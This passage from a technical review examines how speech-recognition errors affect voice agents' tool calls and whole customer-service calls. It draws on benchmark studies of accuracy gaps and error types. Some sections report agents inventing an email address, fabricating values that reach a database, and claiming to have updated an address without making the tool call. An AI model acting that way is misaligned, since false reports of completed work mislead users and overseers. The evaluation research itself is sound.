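Developers can reduce the problem, but the fixes can introduce other errors. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activity while it ran, which cut the rate from 86.9% to 27.3% but made its transcripts of real speech slightly worse. A simpler fix is to filter out audio that contains no speech, but the whispering test shows that a filter can also remove a quiet speaker's words.

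### Who gets misheard more often

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. At least half the words were wrong in 23% of Black speakers' recordings, compared with 1.6% of white speakers'.

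Koenecke and colleagues then tested whether the gap in errors between Black and white speakers came from the sound of their speech or from the text the recogniser expected. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, which points to the part of the recogniser that handles sound. Expected text can still make errors more likely in particular sentences. One speaker said "he a pastor", a regular construction in African American English. A text-only language model gave this phrase a perplexity of 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor", where a higher score means the phrase is less expected.

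Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, studied two features of the dialect that cause extra recognition errors: omitting "is" or "are", and shortening final consonants, as in "tes'" for "test". Larger or better-trained versions of a recogniser made fewer errors overall, but did not consistently make fewer of these extra errors. Shortened consonants mostly caused errors in the shortened word itself, with little effect on the word error rate of the whole utterance.

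*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 handled different accents, using eight sets of recordings. In each set, it compared a standard US or southern British accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap in WER ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. A newer system could also be much worse than an older one. On one set of recordings of English with Uganda's Nkore accent, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher than the Whisper version released before it.

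Tay and colleagues report better results for accented English, with word error rates between 2.2% and 6.8%. The results are compatible because Tay and colleagues average over many non-native accents, while Metzger and colleagues deliberately pick the worst. A company whose customers mostly share one accent should test that accent, since neither an average nor a worst case will represent those customers.

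Speech recognisers can make far more errors with children than with older adults. Tay and colleagues tested seven systems, which had WERs between 18.2% and 29.4% for English-speaking children but below 3% for speakers aged 50 and over. The second result may not apply to very old people, whose voices may be much weaker than a typical 50-year-old's. The researchers also had a speech synthesiser read the children's sentences in a childlike voice. Whisper's WER was 3.7% on the synthetic voice and 21.7% on the real children, so a test that relies on synthetic speakers can miss most of the errors that occur with real children.

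The largest differences involve speech impairments. Dysarthria is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech, and can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial services in September 2025. WER was 1–8% for mild dysarthria, 18–32% for moderate and 52–69% for severe. The study had only eight speakers and excluded utterances of one or two words, which are common in voice control. Even so, no service came close to usable accuracy for the severe group, which includes people who may depend on voice control because they can't easily use a keyboard.

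### Current accuracy and what the average hides

Good recognisers now get roughly one word in 20 wrong on clear English, and sometimes fewer. Error rates vary much more on difficult speech.

| English speech | WER | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Read aloud, clean recording | 4.1% (average of seven systems) | Tay and colleagues |
| Dictated in a quiet room | 3.9% to 13.6% | Mansoor and colleagues |
| Dictated in a whisper | 4.2% to 46.6% | Mansoor and colleagues |
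| Conversation, clean recording | 19.9% (average) | Tay and colleagues |
| Conversation, telephone quality | 20.5% to 22.9% (averages for two types of line) | Tay and colleagues |
| Conversation, echoing room | 31.9% (average) | Tay and colleagues |

Sending a conversation over a phone line adds at most three percentage points to the error rate, compared with nearly 16 for moving from reading aloud to natural conversation. Human listeners had an average error rate of 4.7% on a sample of the recordings in Tay and colleagues' test, so most of the speech was intelligible.

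Those figures date from March 2026, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Mansoor and colleagues tested more recent systems in October and November, but used one speaker for the dictation and counted "seven" as an error when the correct text had "7". Their results also show that a low WER in a quiet room doesn't guarantee a low one in other conditions. Zoom's recogniser went from 7.4% in a quiet room to 34.7% on whispered speech, while OpenAI's went from 7.3% to 8.8%.

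Distance from the microphone also affects accuracy. Parashar and colleagues compared one recogniser's transcripts of meetings and dinner parties recorded by distant microphones with its transcripts of the same speech recorded by microphones close to each speaker. By that comparison, 16% to 25% of the word pieces in the distant-microphone transcripts were wrong. The method misses words that the recogniser got wrong in both versions, so the total error was probably higher.

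A low average WER can hide serious errors because names and numbers make up a small share of what people say. Suppose a caller says 200 words, ten of which give a name, an address and an amount. If the recogniser gets five of those ten wrong and every other word right, its WER is only 2.5%. Predicting likely words also helps least with names, so recognisers tend to make more errors on them.

Baumgartner and colleagues found this mismatch in real systems. AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro had the lowest WER of the 19 systems, at 4.3%, but ranked twelfth at preserving exact values, with 84.5% correct. OpenAI's gpt-live-transcribe had a higher WER, 5.9%, but preserved the most values, 91.8%. Each recording contained about five values, and even this system got all of them right in only 68.7% of recordings.

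Across all 19 systems, lower WER was only weakly correlated with better recovery of values (rank correlation −0.28, where −1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly). An earlier version of the study, which tested 12 systems and scored WER differently, reported −0.73, which would make WER a fairly good guide. The strength of the relationship is therefore uncertain. The test gave the recognisers no hints, such as a customer list or the expected format of an account number, so an agent that supplies them may recover more values.

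## Which transcription errors change the tool call

A transcription error causes an unintended action only when the language model writes a wrong tool call and the tool accepts it. Otherwise, either the model writes the same call it would have written for the correct words, or the tool rejects the wrong call.

### Ignored, rejected or carried out

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user tells a thermostat "Set the temperature to 22", and the recogniser writes "a" instead of "the". The model still writes `set_temp(22)`, because the call needs only a function and a number, and the error affected neither. A model can sometimes correct a more serious error too, if the rest of the conversation makes clear what the user must have said.

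Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, which announces a test of spoken tool use built with UC Berkeley, describes a call that the tool rejects. A user wants to move `final_report.pdf` into a new folder, but the transcript has "final report.pdf", with a space instead of the underscore. The agent copies that name into the call, the tool returns an error because no such file exists, and the agent asks the user where the file is. The recogniser may have got every word right, since people seldom pronounce an underscore, but a misheard file name would fail in the same way. The agent also says it has already created the new folder, so a rejected call can leave a task half done.

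If the recogniser writes "32" for "22", the thermostat is set to 32, because `set_temp(32)` is a well-formed call with a possible temperature. *BFCL Audio*, the later conference paper on the Salesforce and Berkeley test, gives the example of an assistant that mishears "Austin" as "Boston" and books the wrong flight. Unlike the missing file, which is a visible failure, these are silent failures, because no part of the system signals that anything is wrong.

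Whether a wrong value fails visibly depends largely on what share of the possible values are real. Most wrong file names match no file, but almost any number near 22 is a sensible temperature. Salesforce describes a caller whose employer identification number is transcribed with one wrong digit, and expects the tool call to fail. It will fail if no employer has that number. If one in ten possible numbers is in use, and those are spread evenly, about one in ten such errors will match another employer.

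*SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for audio-native agents, compared runs of the same tasks in text and in speech. A misheard value appeared in 32% of the spoken runs, against 2% of the text runs. Typically the agent chose the right tool and argument but got one digit of a zip code or one letter of a name wrong. Tool errors rose less, from 26% of text runs to 42% of spoken runs. This suggests that the tools accepted some of the wrong values, although the figures don't match individual errors to individual rejections.

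### One wrong word at a time

Wang and colleagues built a test called SpeechEvalX to find out which words matter most, changing correct transcripts one word at a time. They made seven altered versions of each of 210 requests. All versions of a request had the same number and type of edits, such as one substitution, so they differed only in the role of the altered word. The correct tool call was still the one for the original request, because a recogniser's mistake doesn't change what the user wanted.

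A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then wrote a tool call from the correct transcript and from each altered one. A pair is "harmed" if the model was right with the correct transcript and wrong with the altered one. It is "rescued" if the reverse happened. The paired loss is the net damage over all pairs:

paired loss = (harmed − rescued) ÷ all pairs

In the 210 pairs testing negations, such as "not", the edit turned a right answer wrong in 58 and a wrong answer right in 4. In the other 148, the model was either right both times or wrong both times. The net loss is (58 − 4) ÷ 210 = 0.257, or 25.7 percentage points. Counting only the 58 would exaggerate the damage, since any small change to a prompt can change a model's answer in either direction.

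| Altered word | Harmed | Rescued | Loss in points | Loss with a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58 | 4 | 25.7 | 23.3 |
| Number, date or identifier | 51 | 5 | 21.9 | 19.0 |
| Name of a person, place or product | 40 | 4 | 17.1 | 15.7 |
| Word that selects the action | 30 | 4 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| Other argument value | 24 | 4 | 9.5 | 8.6 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 8 | 2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
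| Other unimportant word | 5 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Word error rate counts all these edits equally, yet a wrong negation did about nine times as much damage as a wrong function word. The order of the top two rows is less certain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (20.0 to 31.9 points for negations and 16.7 to 27.6 for numbers). The second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, produced the same ranking.

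The design makes the comparison fair but somewhat artificial. Recognisers make some of these errors more often than others, and the edits don't reflect which words sound alike. Each of the 210 requests also had to contain a suitable place for every kind of edit, so the requests were probably more detailed than ordinary commands.

### What the wrong calls looked like

The seven kinds of edit harmed 216 pairs in total. In 103 of them (47.7%), the model chose the right tool and the right arguments but filled in a wrong value. Another 48 had missing or invalid arguments, 42 used the wrong tool, 17 involved a wrong decision about whether to call a tool, and 6 were malformed.

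A simple check of the call's form would catch the malformed calls and many of those with bad arguments. It would miss wrong values and wrong tools, which account for 145 of the 216 cases (67%). Some of those calls would still fail visibly, as the request for the missing file did. The number is unknown because the study compared the written calls with the correct ones and never executed them. Xu and colleagues note more generally that this type of test shows that an agent formed a call, but not that the call was authorised or succeeded.

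*Two-Pass Low Latency End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2022) reports a transcription error that changed the action itself. A user said "please tell me the score of the game", but the system transcribed this as "please tell me the sports game" and classified it as a request to play a game. A second model, with access to both the recording and the faulty transcript, identified the correct intent.

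Tests that check only the function name miss the most common kind of damage. In an example from *MTVA-Bench* (2026), an agent correctly selects `reschedule_delivery` and would pass such a test, but four other things go wrong on the call.

### Errors made by real recognisers

Wang and colleagues also ran recordings of 594 requests through three recognisers and gave the transcripts to the same Qwen model. Half the requests came from the BFCL Audio test and half from another test, VoiceAgentBench. For 54 of the requests, the correct response was to make no call.

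| Transcript | WER | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | – | 489 (82.3%) |
| Whisper large-v3 | 6.3% | 445 (74.9%) |
| SenseVoice-Small | 7.2% | 435 (73.2%) |
| Paraformer-large | 8.1% | 427 (71.9%) |

Recognition errors therefore reduced the number of correct actions by 44 to 62, or 7.4 to 10.4 percentage points. That is fewer than the 105 requests (17.7%) the model got wrong when given the correct text.

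The natural errors fit the pattern in the edited transcripts. An action failure followed 20 of 42 transcripts with a negation error (48%), 35 of 104 with a number error (34%), 37 of 128 with a name error (29%) and 19 of 201 with a function-word error (9%). Negation errors had the highest failure rate, but name and number errors each accompanied more failures because they were more common. These counts overlap, since one transcript can contain several errors. Function-word errors probably look more harmful here than in the one-word test because some appeared alongside a wrong name or number.

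Both language models in the study are small and date from 2024. A stronger model might correct more errors from context. The tests also covered only English, with at most one tool call per request.

The speech was synthetic, which probably made recognition too easy. Siegel and colleagues at the data company Scale found that many audio-native models did better on synthetic speech than on recordings of people, with some designs losing up to 21.5% on the recordings. They attribute the gap to the hesitations and restarts of natural speech.

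### The same requests typed and spoken

Another way to measure how much speech worsens an agent's performance is to give it the same request typed and spoken. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) converted two existing text tests into audio, keeping the original tools and correct answers. They took 313 requests that needed a tool call from one of the tests, Confetti, and had six synthetic voices read each one. They gave three models the typed request, the audio, and a transcript of the audio from a separate speech recogniser.

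| Model | Typed | Audio | Transcript of the audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

These models scored between 1.7 and 5.2 points lower with speech input, a smaller drop than in SpeechEvalX. One likely reason is that Confetti gives partial credit for a text argument that is close in meaning to the correct one, whereas SpeechEvalX required the arguments to match under fixed rules. An argument that earns partial credit can still fail in use, for example when a tool needs the exact surname to look up a customer.

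Although the average losses were small, Laskar and colleagues also found many cases in which a model wrote exactly the right call for the typed request but failed on the audio. Out of 1,878 spoken trials per model (six voices reading 313 requests), there were 229 such failures for Gemini (12%), 254 for GPT-Realtime (14%) and 329 for Qwen3-Omni (18%). Qwen3-Omni had the most failures of this kind even though it had the smallest average loss from typed text to audio. Either it did better on many other requests when it heard them, or its answers varied from one run to the next whatever the input. The researchers used a setting that allows random variation, so some of the failures might have appeared if they had given the model the typed request twice.

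Wrong argument values were again the largest category, at 57% of these failures for Gemini, 54% for GPT-Realtime and 40% for Qwen3-Omni. But 26% to 37% were wrong decisions about whether to act, compared with 8% of the harmed pairs in SpeechEvalX. Audio may change a model's behaviour in ways that a single wrong word in text does not. *BFCL Audio* also lists "babbling instead of acting" among voice systems' worst mistakes.

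Salesforce reported that the cascades in its BFCL Audio test typically scored 10–20% lower than the same language models did on typed requests, mainly because they mishandled dictated names and values. Their scores fell even though the test didn't penalize agents for asking how to spell a name. The speech-to-speech models' scores fell further, and Salesforce suspects the reason is weak training in tool use. Laskar and colleagues found no consistent advantage for either design in newer models.

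Part of the BFCL Audio loss may come from the wording rather than the sound. The benchmark's developers rewrote the typed requests as casual speech before recording them, so "Find his contact information for me" became a rambling question with an "um" and a spelled-out surname. Laskar and colleagues show that wording alone can have a large effect. When they replaced details in the typed Confetti requests with vaguer phrases, such as "that day" for a date, but left enough context to work out the meaning, Qwen3-Omni's score fell by 24.6 points. That is more than ten times the drop when it went from typed text to audio.

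### Requests that need no call

Sometimes an agent should answer directly, ask a question or say that none of its tools can help, instead of calling a tool. When2Call, the second test that Laskar and colleagues converted, measures this decision with 300 requests. Qwen3-Omni made a call in 92.7% of the spoken cases that needed one, but it avoided making a call in only 43.9% of the cases that did not. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 85.2% and 73.1%, and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live scored 74.1% and 58.8%.

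Without matching figures for typed requests, it isn't clear how much of this tendency to act comes from speech. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that recognition errors add only a little. Their model rightly made no call in 48 of 54 cases with correct text, compared with 44 to 46 with the three recognisers' transcripts. The sample is small, and Laskar and colleagues did not test this model.

A model that readily makes tool calls is more likely to act on a garbled or invented sentence when it should ask a question. This habit makes transcription errors more dangerous, even if it has nothing to do with speech.

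### Why added noise changed little

Laskar and colleagues also mixed the synthetic speech with recordings of traffic, cafés, kitchens and other settings. Qwen3-Omni, the only model they tested this way, did only slightly worse with the added noise. The noise did not cause many recognition errors, so this result is compatible with the evidence that even small ones can ruin a call.

At the loudest noise setting, the speech was about three times as powerful as the noise. Two experts who checked 300 clips judged that 94.3% of the noisy ones preserved the content of the request, compared with 97.7% of the clean ones. Whisper's WER rose from 3.4% to 4.3% on the clearest synthetic voices and from 4.9% to 8.2% on the least clear. The WER was almost the same at the quietest noise setting as at the loudest.

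The noise therefore added roughly one to three wrong words per hundred, and many of those would have been irrelevant to the tool call. In SpeechEvalX, each percentage point of WER lowered the share of correct actions by about 1.2 points. If that rate held here, the noise would have reduced the share by between one and four points, which roughly fits a "modest" effect.

Harsher conditions do more damage. *BFCL Audio* reports that even the best system lost about 10% with added noise, accents and stumbles, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of noise. Cascades also lost 10 points with the café noise in EVA-Bench, described earlier. The result for Qwen3-Omni shows little more than that one model can cope with mild noise over clear speech.

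### Does word error rate predict understanding?

Researchers have doubted WER as a guide to understanding for more than 25 years. In 1998, a team at AT&T found that a slight gain in word accuracy produced a disproportionately large gain in call-routing accuracy. *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy* (Wang, Acero and Chelba, 2003) provided the clearest early demonstration. It compared two language models in the same recogniser, both used to predict what people say when asking about flights. The first predicted each word from the two before it. The second also predicted phrases that fitted the travel software's categories, such as a departure city after "from".

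The second version had a higher word error rate than the first (12.0% against 8.2%), but it misidentified the type of request less often (5.6% against 7.9%) and made fewer errors in details such as cities (9.8% against 11.6%). In one sentence, it turned "that flies from Memphis" into "the flights from Memphis", which did no harm. The first version turned "Alaska airlines" into "last the airlines" and lost the name of the airline.

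However, when Wang, Acero and Chelba repeated the experiment with a more accurate recogniser, the two versions had almost the same rate of errors in details (8.8% and 9.0%). They concluded that such errors follow WER more closely when WER is low. Good recognisers now usually have a low WER on clear speech, so the 2003 paper is weaker evidence about them than its frequent citation suggests.

Sanders and Le (2004), in *Effects of Speech Recognition Accuracy on the Performance of DARPA Communicator*, analysed more than 1,700 calls to eight experimental travel-booking systems. Task completion fell roughly linearly as word error rate (WER) rose, even at high error rates, and most calls with a WER of 50% or less still succeeded. But recognition accuracy left much of the variation in success unexplained. Its effect was also smaller in 2001 than in 2000, which Sanders and Le attribute to better ways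 of completing a task despite errors.

These findings are compatible. A recogniser that gets many more words wrong will usually get more of the important ones wrong too, so WER is a useful guide to large differences between recognisers and to averages over many calls. The three recognisers in SpeechEvalX, for example, ranked in the same order by WER and by correct actions. WER is much less useful for choosing between two good recognisers, as the comparison of 19 systems in the previous section showed, and it is almost useless for predicting whether a particular call will go wrong.

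How much WER matters also depends on the task. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, tested four language models on transcripts of meetings and interviews with increasing numbers of errors. Summaries did not get significantly worse until WER reached about 20%, although the threshold varied from 7% to 30% between models. In SpeechEvalX, a WER of 6.3% lowered the score by 7.4 points. The models and scores differ, but a plausible reason for the gap is that a name may come up a dozen times in a long meeting, whereas a command usually includes the house number only once.

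Shapira and colleagues then corrected one type of word at a time. For summaries and questions about the text, correcting names usually gave the most improvement per word fixed, and correcting only verbs gave little. The finding on names also applies to voice agents, but the finding on verbs may not, because a verb such as "cancel" often selects the tool, and errors in words that select the action caused a 12.4-point drop in SpeechEvalX.

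### Replacements for word error rate

*SMART* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the worse transcript has the lower WER. A speaker said, "There are no new memories added; you have not changed the story." One recogniser dropped "not", which reversed the meaning of the second half of the sentence but gave a WER of only 8.3%. Another kept the sentence intact but added "Uh, well" at the start, which gave a WER of 16.7%.

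Character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, does not solve this problem. *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation* (2026) recommends it as the default, together with a check on meaning, because WER was not the best predictor of which transcripts people preferred. The paper leaves open whether those preferences predict success in practical tasks, and there is reason to doubt that character error rate suits commands. In "Set the temperature to 22", changing "22" to "32" would overheat the room but alters only one of 25 characters, an error rate of 4%. Changing "the" to "a" takes three edits, so this harmless error has a rate of 12%.

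Other measures are designed to compare meanings. *Semantic Distance* (2021) proposed one for systems that extract intents and details from speech. Such measures typically use a language model to turn the correct sentence and the transcribed one into lists of numbers, then calculate how far apart the two lists are. Semantic-WER still counts word errors but gives extra weight to those in names and in words that carry sentiment.

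Wang and colleagues tested how well these ideas predict which errors will break a tool call. They used ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a predictor rates an altered transcript that led to a wrong call as riskier than one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. A predictor that used the amount and type of editing, the sentence length and the source of the request scored 0.62. Adding the distance in meaning raised this to 0.68, and Semantic-WER raised it to 0.70. Including whether the error affected any word that mattered to the task raised it to 0.73, and identifying that word's role, such as number or negation, raised it to 0.78. General measures of meaning improve the prediction, but information about the task adds at least as much.

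Measures of meaning can also flag too many harmless errors. Gu and colleagues asked five people to judge whether each of 600 wrongly transcribed segments from lessons and talks changed the meaning. BERTScore, a widely used measure of similarity, caught 91% of the harmful errors, but only 21% of the segments it flagged were harmful. A language-model judge from *Interactive ASR* (2026) caught 96%, but only 30% of the segments it flagged were harmful.

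*Interactive ASR* had reported much better results for its judge, including a 0.87 correlation with human opinion on one set of English recordings. But it tested whole sentences, with equal numbers that the model had labelled equivalent and not equivalent, whereas Gu and colleagues used short segments in which most errors were harmless. A judge that flags too many errors scores worse when more of them are harmless.

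Gu and colleagues did better with their own method, SMART, which gives a language model the surrounding sentences and a fixed list of questions about each error. It caught 83% of the harmful errors, and 86% of its warnings were correct. When asked directly, without the list, the same model caught 73%, and 76% of its warnings were correct. These results come from the method's designers and measure agreement with human readers, who judged whether errors changed the meaning, not whether they changed a tool call. A reader might consider "final report" and "final_report" identical, even though they name different files.

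Developers can find out which transcription errors change a voice agent's tool calls by giving the agent the correct transcript and the recogniser's version separately, then comparing the calls it makes, as in SpeechEvalX. The result applies only to that agent and its tools, so they have to repeat the test when either changes. The test also requires a correct transcript, which is available in testing but not during a live call.

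## How errors carry through a conversation

Most of the tests in the previous section end after one request and one tool call. A phone call to a shop or a bank lasts several minutes, and transcription errors do more harm in a longer conversation. A word misheard early can block or corrupt the steps that depend on it. An agent that tries to answer quickly may also act before the user has finished or corrected the request.

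### A misheard name at the start of a call

A shop's agent usually has to find the caller's account before it can change an order. If the caller's surname is Patel and the agent transcribes it as "Battle", the lookup usually fails, and the caller can't get anything done.

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) measured how often voice agents complete whole customer service calls. It used 278 tasks from an existing text test, covering a shop, an airline and a telecom company, but had a simulated caller speak instead of type. A language model wrote the caller's words and a speech synthesiser voiced them. A call succeeded only if the database ended up in the correct state and the agent had given the caller any information the task required.

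| Agent | Clean audio | Realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (grok-voice-agent) | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI (gpt-realtime-1.5) | 49% | 35% |
| Google (gemini-live-2.5-flash) | 31% | 26% |

The clean calls used an American accent with no background noise or interruptions, though still at telephone quality. The realistic calls added other accents, street or household noise, gaps in the audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks to other people. GPT-5, working in text, completed 85% of the same tasks.

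GPT-5 could reason for as long as it needed, while the voice agents ran on different models and had to reply within a second or two, so the 34-point gap between GPT-5 and the best voice agent doesn't measure mishearing. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, completed 54% of the tasks, only three points more than xAI's agent on clean audio.

A call can fail without the agent taking an unintended action. For example, an agent that never gets past the account lookup changes nothing. Ray and colleagues don't report how many failures involved a wrong change.

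### What went wrong in 91 failed calls

Two people examined 91 failed calls and labelled the first critical error in each. They traced 14 failures to the simulated caller and 77 to the agent.

| Agent's first critical error | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| Logical error | 13 | 16 |
| Transcription error | 10 | 16 |
| Invented information | 6 | 6 |
| Failure to respond | 1 | 4 |
| Running out of time | 4 | 1 |

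Logical errors, such as cancelling the wrong item or forgetting half of a request, were therefore at least as common as transcription errors in both groups. The true share of transcription errors among all failures is probably even lower, because the selection of calls left out tasks that are hard to reason about. The clean calls came from tasks that two text models had solved and most voice agents had not, and the realistic calls came from tasks that most voice agents had solved with clean audio.

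The two categories also overlap somewhat. If an agent didn't ask for a spelling when its instructions required one, the raters counted that as a logical error, so a misheard name could contribute to a failure they classified as logical.

Even so, Ray and colleagues say that identifying the caller was the main bottleneck in both groups. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and they could not proceed until the lookup worked. The agents already had instructions to ask for spellings letter by letter, and to ask again after a failed lookup. In the realistic calls, some agents stopped responding after several failed attempts. The paper does not report how many calls failed at this step, but the finding fits the very low scores for names in τ-Elicitation.

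One call that the paper prints in full shows that mishearing may cause only a small part of a failure. The caller, Mei Patel, spoke with a strong Sichuan accent from a busy street. She wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle for an easier one and correct her address. Google's agent made up an email address, "pat.doe@example.com", and looked it up before she had given one. The lookup matched nobody, so it did no harm. The agent then interrupted her while she was spelling her surname, so "P" arrived in one turn and "A, T, E, L" in the next. It still combined the letters correctly and found her account.

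It also heard that her house number should be 445, not 443, and corrected her profile. After that, the call went wrong for other reasons. The caller said "Yes, please" to a new puzzle, but the agent didn't reply and never made the exchange. It said it had updated the address on her order, but it had made no tool call to do so. It made one of the four changes the task required.

### Accents, noise and interruptions

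Ray and colleagues also added the difficulties one at a time to the 114 retail tasks.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| Noise and poor connection | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| Accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| Interruptions, coughs and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All of these | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents lowered scores the most on average, but almost all of the drop came from two of the three agents. xAI's agent lost 18 points, OpenAI's lost 11, and Google's lost one. A company that chose xAI's agent for its overall score could therefore have served callers with these accents worse than it would have expected from the average.

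The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. OpenAI's agent scored 71% on clean audio in this run but averaged 67.5% over two runs, so it must have scored about 64% in the second. That difference of about 7 points is larger than the change noise caused for any agent. Chance may also explain why xAI's agent did better with every difficulty at once (39%) than with accents alone (30%).

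The OpenAI model that lost 11 points here was among the speech-to-speech agents that handled a French accent well in Bogavelli and colleagues' test. Both tests used synthetic speech, but they differ in ways that could explain the gap. Ray and colleagues' five voices represented speakers from Dhaka, Sichuan, Senegal and Maharashtra and an American woman in her eighties, and some of these accents may be harder than the French one. Their instructions to the synthesiser also changed the callers' mood and pace, and one voice was supposed to sound far away. Bogavelli and colleagues criticise this mixing of accent and personality, though their own French condition doesn't isolate the accent either, because it used a different voice from the baseline.

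### Newer scores

The models in those tables came out between December 2025 and February 2026, and scores have since risen a lot. Sierra, the company that created the test, reports in its post *τ-voice* that xAI's grok-voice-think-fast-1.0 reached 67% in April 2026, compared with 30% for OpenAI's best model in August 2025. The 67% appears to be for realistic audio, because Sierra describes the latest jump as 29 points, which puts the previous best at 38%, and that was the top score on realistic audio. Newer voice models have come out since April, including OpenAI's GPT-Live-1, so the best score today may well be higher.

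Sierra attributes the jump to the new xAI model's explicit reasoning before it answers. That is plausible, because many of the earlier failures were logical errors. Better reasoning could also help with names, for example by leading the agent to combine letters from several turns or try a second spelling. But the new model still failed about one call in three, scoring 67%, and Sierra gives no breakdown of its errors, so it isn't clear whether it mishears fewer names or recovers better when it does.

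### Cascades and audio-native agents over whole calls

EVA-Bench shows more directly how misheard details affect the rest of a call, because it checked the recogniser's transcript as well as the final database. It checked the transcript only for key details such as names, dates and confirmation codes. Across seven cascades, the share of these details that the recogniser got right correlated very strongly with the share of tasks the agent completed (r = 0.93). Cascades that got fewer than 70% of the details right completed 37% of tasks on average, and the others completed 60%.

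Such a strong link is to be expected when a task needs many details, because each detail adds a chance of error, as each letter does in a spelled code. The healthcare tasks in Bogavelli and colleagues' test need 8.7 tool calls on average, and callers have to read out professional registration numbers, licence numbers and one-time codes.

Seven cascades are too few to separate the recogniser's effect on task completion from the effects of other differences between them. Two used the same recogniser, Deepgram's Nova-3, and had similar transcription scores, but the one with the stronger language model completed 61% of tasks and the other completed 47%.

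On clean audio, the two designs completed tasks at about the same rate. The seven cascades averaged 51% and the three speech-to-speech agents 52%, and the best agent of each kind completed 74%. The cascades were more sensitive to accents and noise, as described earlier, and the difference was largest when the audio had both. In that condition, the cascades lost 19 points on average, while the speech-to-speech agents lost no more than about five.

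Speech-to-speech agents also identified the caller more often, in 88% of calls against 77% for the cascades. Mishearing doesn't account for all of that gap. One cascade identified 85% of callers overall, but 94% in calls that ended properly. In many of the calls that didn't, the agent had gone silent.

Short answers often triggered these silences. In five of the seven cascades, 52% to 68% of the calls that ended in silence did so after the caller said fewer than five words, often something like "Yes, that's correct". A caller can therefore approve an action without ever finding out that the agent failed to respond to the approval. Spelled-out names and codes caused silences in every design, mostly while the agent was trying to identify the caller.

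Success in one call is also a weak predictor of success in the next. Bogavelli and colleagues ran each scenario five times. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5 met their standard for accuracy at least once in 71% of scenarios, but they estimated a 28% chance that it would do so all five times. A company that tries each kind of call once before launch will miss many failures.

### Unclear requests and write actions

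An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way, for example by guessing a number it didn't hear. EVA-Bench therefore includes a faithfulness score, for which a language model reviews the whole conversation. Under its rules, an agent must resolve ambiguous or contradictory input before it proceeds, and get any confirmation that company policy requires before it makes an irreversible change.

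The rules are stricter for write actions. If an agent makes up a value, uses it only in a lookup and quickly catches the mistake, the reviewer can rate this as a minor fault. If the made-up value affects the database, the agent gets the lowest rating for the whole conversation. Across all 12 agents, 43.5% of conversations got that rating, though many got it for other reasons, such as the agent misstating a fee.

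The reviewer found policy violations in 78% of the speech-to-speech agents' conversations, compared with 53% of the cascades'. However, the cascades abandoned more calls, and Bogavelli and colleagues warn that an agent that abandons a call early has fewer chances to break a rule.

Another problem with the overall faithfulness scores is that the reviewer compares a cascade's actions with the transcript its language model received, but an audio-native agent's actions with what the caller meant to say. If the caller says "fifteen" and a cascade's recogniser writes "fifty", the language model can order a delivery to number fifty and still be scored as faithful, because it followed the transcript. An audio-native agent that makes the same mistake can be scored as unfaithful, because the caller never gave that number. This is a fair way to judge a language model on its own, but it doesn't count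 the cascade's transcription errors, which also send deliveries to the wrong address.

### Corrections in mid-sentence

These agents trade off accuracy against speed. The three most accurate cascades in EVA-Bench took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool, which is a long silence on a phone call. An agent could save time by starting work before the user stops talking, but people often change a request while they are making it.

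*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 100 recordings of 12 people describing tasks in their own words on ordinary microphones. Some speakers corrected themselves partway through, as in "to New York, actually, make that Boston". An agent passed only if it called exactly the right tools with the right arguments.

| Agent | All recordings | Self-corrections | Tool calls before the user finished |
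|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 60% | 59% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47% | 17.9% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35% | 16.9% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 35% | 23.2% |
| Grok | 43% | 29% | 41.6% |
| Cascade (Whisper and GPT-4o) | 45% | 18% | Not reported |

The agent that made early tool calls least often handled corrections best, and the one that made them most often handled corrections worst among the five audio-native agents. This pattern is consistent with early calls locking in the wrong value, but five agents are too few to establish that. The samples are also small. The paper counts 21 scenarios with self-corrections, but every self-correction score is a multiple of 1/17, so the results seem to rest on 17 recordings. If so, the top two agents differ by two recordings.

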